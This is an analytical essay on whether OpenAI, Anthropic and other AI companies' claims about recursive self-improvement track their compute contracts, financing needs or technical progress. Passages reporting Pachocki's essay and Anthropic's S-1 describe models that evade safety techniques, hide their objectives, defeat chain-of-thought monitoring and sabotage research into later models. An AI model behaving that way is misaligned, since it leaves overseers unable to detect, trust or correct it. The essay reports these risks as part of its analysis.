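As with the labs' commitments, a cut in spending would be most informative if it had nothing to do with anyone's expectations about AI. Microsoft lowered its planned spending for the year in October 2026 because other companies were late in delivering capacity, but it cut only $5 billion from $175 billion, which is too little to provide much evidence.

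## What OpenAI and Anthropic told investors and the public

The dates and audiences of a lab's statements might show whether a contract changed anyone's mind, which investment figures can't. If contracts led OpenAI and Anthropic to make bolder claims about recursive self-improvement, the bolder claims should have come after the companies signed. If the companies were mainly trying to raise money, they should have made stronger claims to investors than to anyone else.

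### OpenAI before its largest contracts

Sam Altman wrote about self-improving software before OpenAI existed, when he was running Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and had no AI lab to finance. In a March 2015 post on his personal blog, he suggested that regulators could require a person to approve each round of a program's self-improvement.

Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015. A few weeks later, co-founder Ilya Sutskever emailed the others about an article on "hard takeoff", in which an AI becomes so capable so quickly that nobody has time to react. Sutskever argued that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, because an unscrupulous group with enough hardware could otherwise use its research to set off a hard takeoff. OpenAI released the email in 2024 during a dispute with Musk. Sutskever hadn't written it for publication,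 so it is better evidence of what he believed than the company's website is. But one of the recipients, Musk, was also one of the lab's main donors.

OpenAI was less explicit in public. In July 2016 it published a list of problems it wanted people to work on. One was building an agent that could win programming competitions, because a program that writes programs would be "for obvious reasons, very powerful". Its 2018 charter warned of a race in the late stages of AGI development but didn't mention self-improvement.

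OpenAI made one of its most extravagant promises to investors when it owed very little. In May 2019, soon after OpenAI had set up a company that could take investors' money, Altman told an audience in San Francisco that he had no idea how it would earn revenue. He said he had made "a soft promise to investors" that OpenAI would one day build a generally intelligent system and ask it how to make them a return. Microsoft invested $1 billion two months later. OpenAI also warned investors in writing that it might be hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". Altman's promise was about AGI, not recursive self-improvement, but he was already answering a question about revenue by pointing to a technology that didn't exist.

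OpenAI first set a public deadline involving automated research in July 2023. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI that would research how to make other AI systems follow human intentions, and to solve the main technical problems of controlling superhuman AI within four years. It promised the project 20% of the compute it had secured by then, but disbanded the team in May 2024. The plan covered only safety research, and OpenAI presented it as a precaution, not a source of income.

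In his essay of 10 June 2025, which began by declaring a "takeoff", Altman described researchers' use of AI to speed up their own work as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Twenty days later, Oracle disclosed a cloud contract worth more than $30 billion a year, and the press soon identified OpenAI as the customer. The two companies were probably already negotiating when Altman published the essay, which suggests that OpenAI needed the contract before then.

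### The livestream of 28 October 2025

On a public livestream in October 2025, Altman and Pachocki announced that OpenAI aimed to have its research intern by September 2026 and its automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman also gave the $1.4 trillion figure for data centres. OpenAI had announced a $250 billion cloud contract with Microsoft that day and had just finished restructuring its for-profit business, which made it easier to raise money. When someone asked about a public offering, Altman called it the most likely path, given how much capital OpenAI would need.

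Altman said OpenAI was comfortable with the bill because it expected its models' abilities and its revenue to grow. In this explanation, expectations about the technology led to the spending, which is the reverse of the pressure account. He said OpenAI also hoped to build a gigawatt of new capacity every week, but would need more confidence in future models and revenue before committing to that. His explanation is weak evidence for selection, because an executive who had talked himself into optimism would probably say the same.

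He also wrote that OpenAI "may totally fail" to meet its research goals. Such a warning wouldn't normally encourage investors, but it makes missing a deadline less embarrassing for the company.

OpenAI's target date for the automated researcher, March 2028, was about 29 months away, and Altman later said that the $1.4 trillion covered eight years. If OpenAI spent the same amount every month, it would have spent about $420 billion, or 30% of the total, by then. Spending was due to start low and rise, so the real figure would be smaller, and most of the bills would arrive after that date. This schedule is consistent with OpenAI wanting the researcher by March 2028 to help pay for the chips, or with it wanting the chips so that the researcher could run experiments on them.

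Altman relied on more ordinary products to explain how OpenAI would pay its bills. In early November 2025, after the company's finance chief had alarmed people by suggesting that the government might guarantee some of its debts, Altman predicted that revenue would reach hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030. He named business software, consumer devices, robots and the sale of computing capacity. He also mentioned AI that makes scientific discoveries, but admitted that it was hard to be specific about it. His critics were asking about cash, so he had reason to emphasise products that accountants would recognise. Even so, he made little of the opportunity to present automated AI research as a way to cover the company's costs.

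### OpenAI's statements after the February 2026 reset

In March 2026, about a month after the news that OpenAI had given investors its lower compute target, *MIT Technology Review* reported, based on an interview with Pachocki, that building an automated researcher had become the company's "North Star" for the next few years. The target dates were the same as in October. OpenAI wanted the system to work on problems in mathematics, biology and other fields as well as in AI, so the plan was partly a promise about a future product.

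OpenAI then sponsored a conference on recursive self-improvement in San Francisco in May that drew researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*. The attendees were specialists, some of whom OpenAI might have wanted to hire.

OpenAI gave more detail and expressed more worry in the two pieces it published on 6 September 2026. It reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. The journalist Kahn restated this as "more than three days of research output", which is a stronger claim because a day of agent effort may produce much less, or much more, than a day of a researcher's effort.

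In the same piece, OpenAI admitted that it didn't yet know "how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), where "aligned" means that the resulting AI would do what people intended. OpenAI kept its March 2028 target for an automated researcher. The two statements are compatible because that target is not a date for recursive self-improvement. An automated researcher could run projects under human supervision without ever taking charge of designing its successor.

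Pachocki's essay, *An Alien Mind*, gave reasons to fear the technology he was trying to build. AI companies check for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. He wrote that this method was becoming less reliable and expected progress to depend increasingly on whether developers could trust their monitoring. His strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models was that they were needed to build defences. Kahn called this circular, because the remedy for dangerous AI would be more powerful AI. The argument is circular only if the models that build the defences are as hard to control as the ones they defend against, and Pachocki didn't settle whether they would be.

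Pachocki's warnings are hard to explain as an attempt to please investors, particularly because he also hoped for a voluntary slowdown. But he wrote that "getting there" was not the core challenge of automating AI research, which assures readers that OpenAI will succeed. An investor could find that assurance more persuasive in an essay whose author sounds frightened than in an advertisement.

### Anthropic's 2023 pitch to investors

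Anthropic had made a related argument to investors more than three years earlier. In April 2023, TechCrunch reported on a fundraising document in which the company sought up to $5 billion over two years. Anthropic planned to build a model ten times as capable as the best then available, which would require spending about $1 billion over the next 18 months. It told investors that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

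An early lead might become permanent, for example, because the leader earns enough from its products to buy more chips than anyone else, or because its models help to build the next ones. Anthropic's prediction in its document that such models could automate large parts of the economy supports the first explanation. Anthropic also called its planned model a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching". TechCrunch connected this phrase, which sounds like recursive self-improvement, with constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic had already published. In that method, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and its developers train it on the results but still design the next model themselves.

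The document is therefore good evidence that Anthropic used the prospect of a permanent lead to raise money before it had large compute contracts, but weaker evidence that it was promising recursive self-improvement. The forecast has not held up well so far. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models did poorly compared with OpenAI's in the third quarter of 2026, so companies that were behind could still catch up.

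### Amodei's essays and Clark's 60% estimate

Amodei's public writing became more definite about self-improvement between 2024 and 2026. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he rejected the idea that an intelligence could build on itself and transform the world within days, because physical experiments and other practical limits would slow it. That argument concerns how quickly AI could change the world, and it doesn't rule out rapid progress in AI research itself.

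In January 2025, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the US government to restrict China's access to advanced chips. He argued that AI systems could eventually help to make smarter ones, so a country with a temporary lead might turn it into a lasting advantage. Anthropic had made much the same argument about companies in its 2023 pitch to investors, so the essay shows that it didn't make the claim only to investors. Anthropic may have believed the argument all along and used it wherever it was relevant, or it may have kept using it because it had already proved useful.

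A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's work on its next models. He thought one generation of AI might be building the next by itself in only one or two years, between January 2027 and January 2028. In the preceding months, Anthropic had agreed to spend tens of billions of dollars on compute. Its coding agents had also improved a lot since October 2024, so technical progress could explain the new forecast just as well as the spending commitments could.

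In early May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). This often-repeated forecast was Clark's own, not an official company estimate, and it was narrower than many retellings suggest. An AI could train its successor without making it much better, or could do so once and then run out of improvements. We therefore can't infer from Clark's forecast how likely he thought it was that the ratio R would exceed 1, or that an intelligence explosion would follow.

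*When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published a month later, gave no date. It showed "closing the loop" as a future stage labelled "20XX?" and described recursive self-improvement as "not inevitable". Clark was one of the two authors. The missing date more likely reflects a company being more careful than one of its founders, especially when it is about to sell shares, than a change in Clark's own view over four weeks. Anthropic (2026) had announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, and US law restricts how a company can promote its shares before investors have a prospectus.

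Fortune (2026) also noted that Anthropic was calling for an industry-wide pause just as it prepared to go public. The piece also contained figures that investors would like. Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its systems, and engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before. But the company had begun preparing for an offering much earlier. In December 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that it had hired Wilson Sonsini, the law firm later named on the cover of the S-1, to work on one. On that timetable, Amodei's January essay and Clark's forecast also came from a company preparing to sell shares. Everything Anthropic published in 2026 came after those preparations began, so the June date can't show that the offering caused the claim.

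### "Closing the loop" as a business plan

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, wrote in his ten main takeaways from the S-1 that Anthropic's core business plan is closing the loop, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. This is his summary, not the filing's wording, and it combines what Anthropic intends with a judgement about how important that is to the business.

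The S-1 passages journalists quoted support parts of his summary. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reported that Anthropic acknowledged its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quoted the company as saying that its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and do more and more of its research. Together, these passages show that Anthropic needs to stay at the frontier and uses AI to do so. We can conclude that closing the loop is the core of the plan only if we also assume that a lab can't stay at the frontier without it. Pachocki made that assumption explicit for OpenAI. Mowshowitz, who had studied the filing closely, attributes it to Anthropic as well.

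Even if he is right, companies routinely warn in prospectuses that they will lose customers if they fail at something their rivals manage. A car maker might warn that it will lose sales if it can't produce cheaper batteries. Such a warning shows which technology the company considers necessary, but not when it expects to have that technology or whether it needs it to pay bills it has already incurred. Anthropic looks able to pay for its current contracts from ordinary revenue if that revenue keeps growing, so the warning that it will fall behind without the technology is more about competition than about debt.

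### The pitch and the risk factors

Risk factors, the section of an S-1 that lists what could go wrong, fill about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages. In June, Anthropic had presented Claude's growing role in its work mainly as evidence of faster progress, but in October it described the same trend as a danger. It warned that models that misbehaved while doing research "could undermine that work" or introduce weaknesses into later models, and that it might lose track of what was happening in its own operations. It also warned that it might become less able to measure whether models are aligned, because they had become better at evading some safety techniques and hiding their objectives. Anthropic also uses AI for safety research, so misbehaving models could damage the research meant to detect their misbehavior.

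Investors therefore received both an attractive and an alarming account of automated research, along with an ordinary financial warning. Mills reports that Anthropic had underestimated its need for compute in the past, but that overestimating demand could leave it paying for expensive equipment it didn't need. Missing some of its obligations could trigger defaults on others. Anthropic could use spare chips for research, but that wouldn't bring in money soon enough to pay its suppliers.

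Readers disagreed about how candid the warnings were. Mills called them the wildest risk factors in the history of public offerings, and Nolan emphasised Anthropic's reference to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz thought the company was downplaying the danger "quite a lot" and trying to sound as normal as possible. The journalists compared Anthropic with other companies that sell shares, while Mowshowitz compared it with what Anthropic had written elsewhere. Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10–25%, so saying that the technology "could" pose such a risk is mild by his standards. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic made the danger sound smaller for investors, but did not necessarily make the technology sound closer.

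The company's position changed again within a week. 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes two additions to the risk factors in the amended S-1 of 2 November. Anthropic disclosed that it had once failed to notice a large acceleration in its own research at the time, and might do so again. It also warned that it could soon reach a threshold for AI-driven acceleration in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. It based this warning on internal measurements and its expectations for its next models. It judged that no existing model had crossed the threshold, but it was still evaluating the data.

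The report's headline claim that recursive self-improvement is close at hand goes further than the passages translated in the report. In a 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic had defined a comparable threshold as two years of average progress in one year. A lab could double its pace like this while the ratio R was still below 1. Anthropic also told investors that it didn't intend to let Claude design frontier models without effective human oversight, even if that became possible, and was considering a policy change to guarantee this.

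凤凰网 mentions the sceptical view that an S-1 is partly an advertisement, so a warning about powerful AI could be a boast. This is possible. On 18 November Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70–78 (Ingram, 2026, *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down*), so the warnings evidently didn't frighten investors much. But the amendment also contained the third-quarter results, and the price doesn't show how much investors paid for growing sales and how much for the prospect of faster research.

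Anthropic may have had a less cynical, legal reason to disclose that it had missed an acceleration. In 2021 a US appeals court held, in a case against Alphabet, that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as only possible when it has already happened. Once Anthropic knew it had missed one acceleration, warning only that it might miss one in future would have been legally dangerous. Companies also tend to over-warn, because investors find it hard to sue over a danger they were told about. Risk factors are therefore better evidence of what has already happened than of how likely a company thinks the other risks are.

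Shareholders will have limited power to act on either the promise or the warning. According to the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. The founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and an independent trust can elect most of the directors. Suppliers can still demand payment, regardless of these arrangements or the company's public purpose.

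### Whether the claims followed the contracts

The table shows the main statements in order, with the commitments that each company had made or was making at the time.

| Date | Company | Claim | Main audience | Commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | OpenAI | AGI will work out how to repay investors | Investors | None on a large scale |
| April 2023 (date of press report) | Anthropic | Leaders in 2025–26 will be impossible to catch | Investors | None on a large scale |
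| October 2025 | OpenAI | Automated researcher by March 2028 | Public and investors | $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft |
| January 2026 | Anthropic | AI may build the next generation alone in 1–2 years | Public and officials | Tens of billions |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | Automated researcher is the main goal, with the same date | Public | Another $100 billion with Amazon |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Clark's estimate of more than 60% by the end of 2028 | Public | Large new contracts with Google and Amazon |
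| September 2026 | OpenAI | Intern achieved, researcher still due in March 2028 | Public | About $730 billion at face value |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | An acceleration threshold may be near | Investors | About $895 billion |

OpenAI's founders were discussing a takeoff in January 2016, and Anthropic was promising investors a permanent lead in 2023. Both came before the companies' large compute contracts, so the contracts can't have caused either. This favours selection, but the evidence is weakened because Altman in 2019 and Anthropic in 2023 were both asking for money, and a company that expects to need capital can exaggerate long before it has any obligations. By June 2026, two start-ups with obligations nowhere near as large as OpenAI's had raised money with the same promise. The Information reports that Recursive Superintelligence raised $650 million and Inherent raised $50 million.

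Dated forecasts are more recent. OpenAI announced its target for a general AI researcher four months after the Oracle contract was disclosed, which is the order expected under the pressure account. But between early September 2025 and the end of February 2026, OpenAI never went much more than ten weeks without news of another large computing deal, so research targets announced on almost any day in that period would have come soon after a new commitment and fit the account too.

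Later events fit the pressure account less well. In the year after the livestream, OpenAI signed well over $100 billion of further contracts and gave the project more prominence, but its target stayed at March 2028. Anthropic's commitments grew much faster between January and May 2026 than before, but Clark's forecast was no bolder than Amodei's. This comparison is rough, since the two men were describing slightly different events and only Clark gave a probability. A company might also avoid setting an earlier public deadline because it would look foolish if it missed it.

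OpenAI didn't soften its claims after it lowered its compute target in February 2026. But its signed contracts were still growing, so this isn't evidence against the idea that financial commitments put pressure on what it claims. OpenAI kept the same research deadline while giving investors a smaller spending figure, which weakly suggests that it didn't think meeting the deadline depended on spending the full $1.4 trillion. Much of that money was due after the March 2028 deadline anyway.

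The record also looks a lot like two rivals responding to each other. From October 2025 onwards, the statements in the table alternate between OpenAI and Anthropic, as we would expect if each were answering the other. But three statements from each company would alternate by chance one time in ten. The pattern also depends on which statements are included, and would break if the table listed Anthropic's June publication separately.

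Two companies are too few to determine how much each explanation contributes, especially when they compete for the same investors, customers and researchers. The dates of internal decisions would be more useful than the dates of announcements. On the day of the livestream, Altman described the research targets as "internal goals", so OpenAI had presumably set them earlier. If it set them before it began negotiating with Oracle, that contract can't explain the target dates. If it chose them while working out how to pay for the contract, there would be a much stronger case that financial pressure influenced the dates.

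## Do companies with larger commitments make stronger claims?

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell little except AI, have relied on outside investors, and have signed enormous contracts. Some of their rivals and suppliers can pay for data centres with profits from advertising, software or retail. If debts or the need for money lead companies to make stronger claims about self-improvement, these rivals and suppliers should make weaker ones than OpenAI and Anthropic.

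For the five large builders, the second column of the table shows the 2026 capital expenditure forecast listed by Wachter and Wachter, divided by the company's 2025 revenue. Oracle's revenue is for the financial year that ended in May 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their capacity, so their figures are for contracts. The figure for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, comes from accounts that leaked shortly before SpaceX bought the company in February 2026.

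| Company | Spending relative to revenue | Dependence on outside money | Prominent claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 28% | Low | Customers pay for AI capacity as fast as Amazon installs it (February 2026; not about self-improvement) |
| Alphabet | 45% | Low | Self-improvement helps to explain Google DeepMind's latest gains (November 2026) |
| Microsoft | 57% | Low | Better performance will come from recursive self-improvement (November 2025) |
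| Meta | 67% | Rising | Labs whose models can't improve themselves won't lead (April 2026) |
| Oracle | 113% | High | Running AI will be a far bigger market than training it (September 2025; not about self-improvement) |
| xAI | Cash use about 24 times revenue in 2025 | High | "We have entered the Singularity" (January 2026) |
| Anthropic | Next 12 months' payments about twice the past year's revenue | High until its public offering | AI may build its successor alone in one to two years (January 2026) |
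| OpenAI | Signed contracts about 20 times 2026 revenue | High | Automated AI researcher by March 2028 (October 2025) |

Amazon planned to spend the most of the five builders, $200 billion, but it doesn't make the strongest claims, so total spending alone doesn't predict the strength of a company's claims. Spending relative to revenue is a better predictor, because the three companies at the bottom of the table make some of the boldest claims. Oracle is the main exception.

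### Meta as its cash ran down

Meta had plenty of money when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made his best-known claim. In the open letter *Personal Superintelligence* (30 July 2025), he wrote that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", and that the improvement was slow but undeniable. He told investors the same day that superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in every way, was coming "sooner rather than later", according to Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat* (2025).

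Futurism complained that the letter gave no details of these glimpses. Zuckerberg could have meant anything from a model that learns from its own answers to an agent that runs experiments. Meta was recruiting top researchers from its competitors that summer, so he may have been writing for those researchers as much as for investors.

In October 2025 Zuckerberg said Meta was "aggressively front-loading" capacity in case AI milestones arrived early, as PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as 'Superintelligence' Drive Accelerates* reported. By this explanation, Meta is spending because it doesn't know when the milestones will arrive. A company that thinks fast progress is only modestly probable might still want the chips ready.

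Zuckerberg made his clearest statement about self-improvement on the April 2026 earnings call, when a Barclays analyst asked whether Meta would stick to consumer products or also pursue "the recursive self-improvement loop". He replied that companies whose models couldn't improve themselves would not have leading models, and therefore not leading products. He called the ability "table stakes", and said people were too quick to equate it with coding, which was only one ingredient (Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026)). His argument is about competition, much like Pachocki's for OpenAI, although Meta had $81 billion in cash and securities and was still generating more cash than it spent.

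That soon changed. Free cash flow is what remains of the money from a company's operations after it has paid for buildings and equipment.

| Meta in 2026, $ billion | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 56.3 | 60.8 | 64.6 |
| Capital expenditure | 19.8 | 31.1 | 34.9 |
| Free cash flow | 12.4 | 0.8 | −2.1 |

Meta's contractual commitments grew by $107 billion in the first quarter, almost half its annual revenue. Its debt rose from $58.7 billion to $83.7 billion between the end of March and the end of June.

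The transcript of Meta's July call, *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), doesn't mention self-improvement. Analysts wanted to know when the spending would pay off, which would have been a good occasion to talk up self-improvement if financial strain made executives do that. Zuckerberg instead talked about revenue the analysts could estimate, from better advertising, subscriptions, personal agents and selling spare computing capacity. Pressure from investors may therefore lead a listed company to emphasise ordinary revenue. The evidence is limited, since he had discussed self-improvement in April only because someone asked.

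Meta's plans also leave it less exposed than a lab with fixed contracts. Its finance chief, Susan Li, said the company was securing land and power for 2028 and beyond but would decide later whether to buy the chips. She expected Meta to find uses for its capacity even if its models were not at the frontier. Zuckerberg added that other companies were offering to rent Meta's compute for much more than it had cost. Renting it out is a good fallback while chips are scarce, but if demand for AI fell, other companies would be trying to rent out their chips too.

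### Two messages from Microsoft

Microsoft was late to talk about building superintelligence partly because of its contract with OpenAI, which explains the timing better than any debt does. The earlier agreement barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025). The companies revised it on 28 October 2025, which freed Microsoft to do so. Nine days later Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, announced a superintelligence team and told Axios that "we are also pursuing RSI, and we should."

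Suleyman was also quite cautious. He told Axios it would take "a good year or two" for his team to produce frontier models. Fortune (2025) reported that he rejected "narratives about a race to AGI" in the announcement. In an interview summarised by Dataconomy, he said he saw no evidence of self-improving systems yet, but thought AI might be able to improve its own code and set its own goals within five to ten years. By December 2026 he expected models to exceed human performance by 2028 at the latest (Lichtenberg (2026), in *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*). The first forecast is about self-improvement and the second is about performance, so they don't prove that he changed his mind. If he did, a year of rapid progress is a more obvious reason than Microsoft's finances. In the quarter to September 2026, the company spent $45.2 billion on capital expenditure and still had $18.6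 billion of free cash flow.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, gives investors a different account. In July 2026 he said that "models are an input", according to CRN's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*. The "continuous learning loop" he promotes is a way for Microsoft's customers to improve their own AI systems with their own data. His opening remarks on the October earnings call didn't mention AI that improves itself. He wanted Microsoft's models to catch up with each leading model three to six months after its release, and to cost far less to train (Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026)).

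Nadella's plan makes sense only if being a few months behind continues to do Microsoft little harm. If the ratio R rose well above 1 at a leading lab, a six-month delay could become an enormous gap in ability. He may doubt that this will happen, or he may think Microsoft is protected because it owns part of OpenAI and has a licence to OpenAI's models until 2032. He also dismissed the idea of relying on "four customers who buy a lot of capacity from you", and said he preferred to sell to thousands of ordinary businesses.

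Microsoft's customers probably influence how strong its claims are. Semafor argued that they don't want superintelligence and would be happy with average intelligence that is extremely reliable. Suleyman told Bloomberg (2025) that companies trust Microsoft because it has been careful. Talk of AI redesigning itself is unlikely to reassure a bank that is choosing an email supplier. Microsoft's capital commitments can't explain why Suleyman talks to journalists about recursive self-improvement while Nadella talks to investors about cost, because both men work for Microsoft.

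### Google DeepMind without a financing problem

Google DeepMind is the best comparison with OpenAI and Anthropic, because it competes with them at the frontier but its parent company can pay most of its bills from advertising and cloud computing. In May 2025 it described AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that tests and refines its own programs. AlphaEvolve had made one of the calculations in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve ran on Gemini, so a model had helped to train its successors. The gain was small, but Google DeepMind's claim was more specific than Zuckerberg's two months later, which mentioned only "glimpses" of self-improvement.

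Demis Hassabis, the lab's co-founder, spoke alongside Amodei at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Amodei thought AI might be only six to twelve months from doing most of a software engineer's work from start to finish, and expected this to speed up the development of new models. Hassabis said it remained to be seen whether the self-improvement loop could close without a person in it. He thought coding and mathematics were easier to automate because a computer can check the answers, whereas testing a prediction in chemistry or physics may require a slow experiment.

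Amodei and Hassabis spoke to the same audience on the same day, and both had access to unreleased models. Amodei, whose company needed outside money, was more confident. This is consistent with the need for money encouraging bold forecasts, but there are other explanations. Anthropic had concentrated on coding, where progress was especially fast, and Hassabis had been giving longer timelines than Amodei for years.

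Hassabis's colleagues have since sounded bolder. Sekhon called recursive self-improvement the logic behind the industry's investment, and Kavukcuoglu credited it with gains the lab had already made. Neither remark contradicts Hassabis, who was talking about a loop that runs without people. Alphabet shows that a company can make strong claims about self-improvement even when it can easily pay for its chips. Kavukcuoglu's remark came about two months after OpenAI made the subject central to its plans, which is consistent with competition as a motive.

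### Suppliers and xAI

If debt leads companies to exaggerate, Oracle should be the most tempted. Its forecast capital expenditure exceeded a year's revenue, and in February 2026 it announced a plan to raise about $50 billion for construction. But in September 2025 its co-founder Larry Ellison stressed to investors the demand from companies using AI, which he expected to be a much larger market than training. Oracle's later forecast that revenue would rise from $67 billion to $90 billion in a year rests largely on signed orders.

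A theory of self-improvement wouldn't help Oracle's lenders judge whether OpenAI can pay, and Oracle can leave the bold claims to OpenAI. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, likewise defended the company's $200 billion plan in February 2026 by pointing to customers who were already paying. Oracle and Amazon may still discuss self-improvement elsewhere, but these two statements show that both had another argument for the spending, which a lab with little revenue lacks.

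xAI had the opposite problem. It used $7.8 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2025, while its revenue in the third quarter was only $107 million. In early January 2026 Musk announced that humanity had entered the singularity, the point at which AI progress becomes too fast for people to predict what follows. Within days, xAI said it had raised $20 billion. The timing looks suspicious, but investors had probably agreed to most of the deal already, and Musk makes dramatic predictions about all his businesses. SpaceX's position has also become more complicated since it bought xAI. It now rents compute to Anthropic, so it earns money from a rival's ambitions as well as its own.

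### Start-ups that promised self-improvement before buying compute

Some start-ups made their claims before they owed anything to a compute supplier, which makes them useful for this comparison. According to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026), Recursive Superintelligence was four months old and had fewer than 30 employees and no product when it announced its $650 million funding round in May 2026, at a valuation of $4.65 billion. It planned to build AI that improves itself in an accelerating loop.

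In July the company signed a $410 million contract with Amazon's cloud division, equal to 63% of the money it had just raised. Its chief executive, Richard Socher, said in Amazon's announcement that as the company's research loops ran autonomously, their advantage "will compound". This implies that R will stay high enough for the gains to keep building. But the company had been promising an accelerating loop since at least May, so the Amazon contract can't have produced the idea. The promise brought in the money that paid for the compute, which is the order we would expect from selection, although the founders also needed the money.

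Other start-ups have raised money in a similar way:

- **Safe Superintelligence**, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024 after leaving OpenAI, raised $1 billion that September and another $2 billion in April 2025. It said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Its promise concerns the destination, and it doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement as the route.
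- **Ricursive Intelligence**, a separate company despite its name, raised about $335 million in two rounds by January 2026. It wants AI to design better chips, which would then train better AI, so its loop runs through hardware.

GV, Alphabet's venture capital arm, co-led Recursive Superintelligence's funding round, and AMD's venture arm and Nvidia also took part, according to SiliconANGLE's *Recursive Superintelligence raises $650M to build self-improving AI models* (2026). GV's *Recursive Superintelligence* argues that AI is code and AI can now write code, so "the self-improvement loop can be closed". This leaves out most of the difficulty, because a model's abilities come largely from its training data and from long, expensive training runs, and writing the code is only part of the work. GV's investment could still be sensible, since venture funds can afford to back companies that are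 unlikely to succeed.

### Chinese labs with less capital

Chinese labs have much less money and fewer advanced chips than American labs. MiniMax, a Shanghai company, raised about $620 million when it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, less than a thousandth of Anthropic's commitments. Two months later it said its M2.7 model had taken part in its own development and could handle 30–50% of the work in the workflow of one of the company's research teams. These claims were as bold as most of those American labs were making at the time.

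DeepSeek is a better test of whether people believe in AGI without outside investors. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, financed it from his hedge fund, and he had no outside shareholders to please or large contracts to justify. In a 2024 interview he said AGI might take two, five or ten years but would arrive within our lifetimes, and that his problem was the American ban on exporting advanced chips to China, not money. His forecast was vaguer than OpenAI's, but he evidently believed in AGI strongly enough to fund DeepSeek himself.

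### Commitments, outside money or type of business

The size of a company's commitments is the weakest predictor of how strong its claims are. Amazon spends a great deal but talks about customers, while Recursive Superintelligence and MiniMax made bold claims with very small commitments.

The type of business best fits the pattern of claims. The companies in the comparison that stake their reputation on frontier research, including Alphabet and Meta, all talk about some form of self-improvement, while suppliers justify spending by pointing to demand. Within Microsoft, too, the claims come from the head of its lab. But this pattern is nearly true by definition. A company that mainly rents out computers has no AI research of its own to speed up with AI, so we learn little from the fact that it talks less about self-improvement.

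The need for outside money may help explain how specific the claims are. OpenAI gave a date for its automated researcher, and Amodei gave one for AI that builds its successor. Zuckerberg said only that models would have to improve themselves "at some point", Suleyman's early estimate was five to ten years, and Hassabis left the question open. A date helps a company raise money because investors want to know when they will be paid. There is therefore some evidence that the need for outside money influences claims, and more than there is for the size of commitments.

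Selection could produce the same pattern. People who expect recursive self-improvement to happen soon have a strong reason to leave a large company and start a lab, and then they need outside money. Recursive Superintelligence's founders had worked at Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Differences in technical progress could also explain some of the pattern. Meta released the first model from its new lab only in April 2026, and Microsoft says it aims to follow the leaders, so neither had as much reason as OpenAI or Anthropic to announce a date.

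The venues also differ. Zuckerberg and Nadella were speaking on earnings calls, where a careless forecast can lead to a lawsuit, while Musk was posting on his own social network and Socher was helping to write a press release. Anthropic became more guarded when it had to file an S-1. Some of the apparent difference between cash-rich companies and the rest may therefore come from whether they are listed or private.

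The eight companies also have financial ties to one another, so they provide fewer than eight independent pieces of evidence. Alphabet owns part of Anthropic and has invested in Safe Superintelligence and Recursive Superintelligence. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Nvidia has invested in most of the labs in the table. When a Google executive says that self-improvement justifies the industry's spending, he is also supporting the value of Google's investments.

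Meta may soon offer a cleaner test of whether needing money leads to stronger claims, because some of its new financial problems are unrelated to AI. It took a $10 billion charge in the third quarter for a settlement over young people's safety, and on 21 October 2026 a judge in New Mexico ordered it to pay $25 billion over a privacy scandal, a ruling it plans to appeal. It is also creating a new class of stock to help pay for AI (Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). If Zuckerberg starts giving dates for self-improving AI while Meta's models improve at their usual pace and its rivals say nothing new, the need for money will be a much more convincing explanation for his claims.

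## Do the claims match measured progress and private belief?

If technical progress explains the labs' confidence, their claims should match their results, and outsiders who have seen the evidence should broadly agree with them. By late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had published enough about their own research to allow a rough check. Whether executives believe what they say is a separate question, on which emails, testimony and interviews provide evidence.

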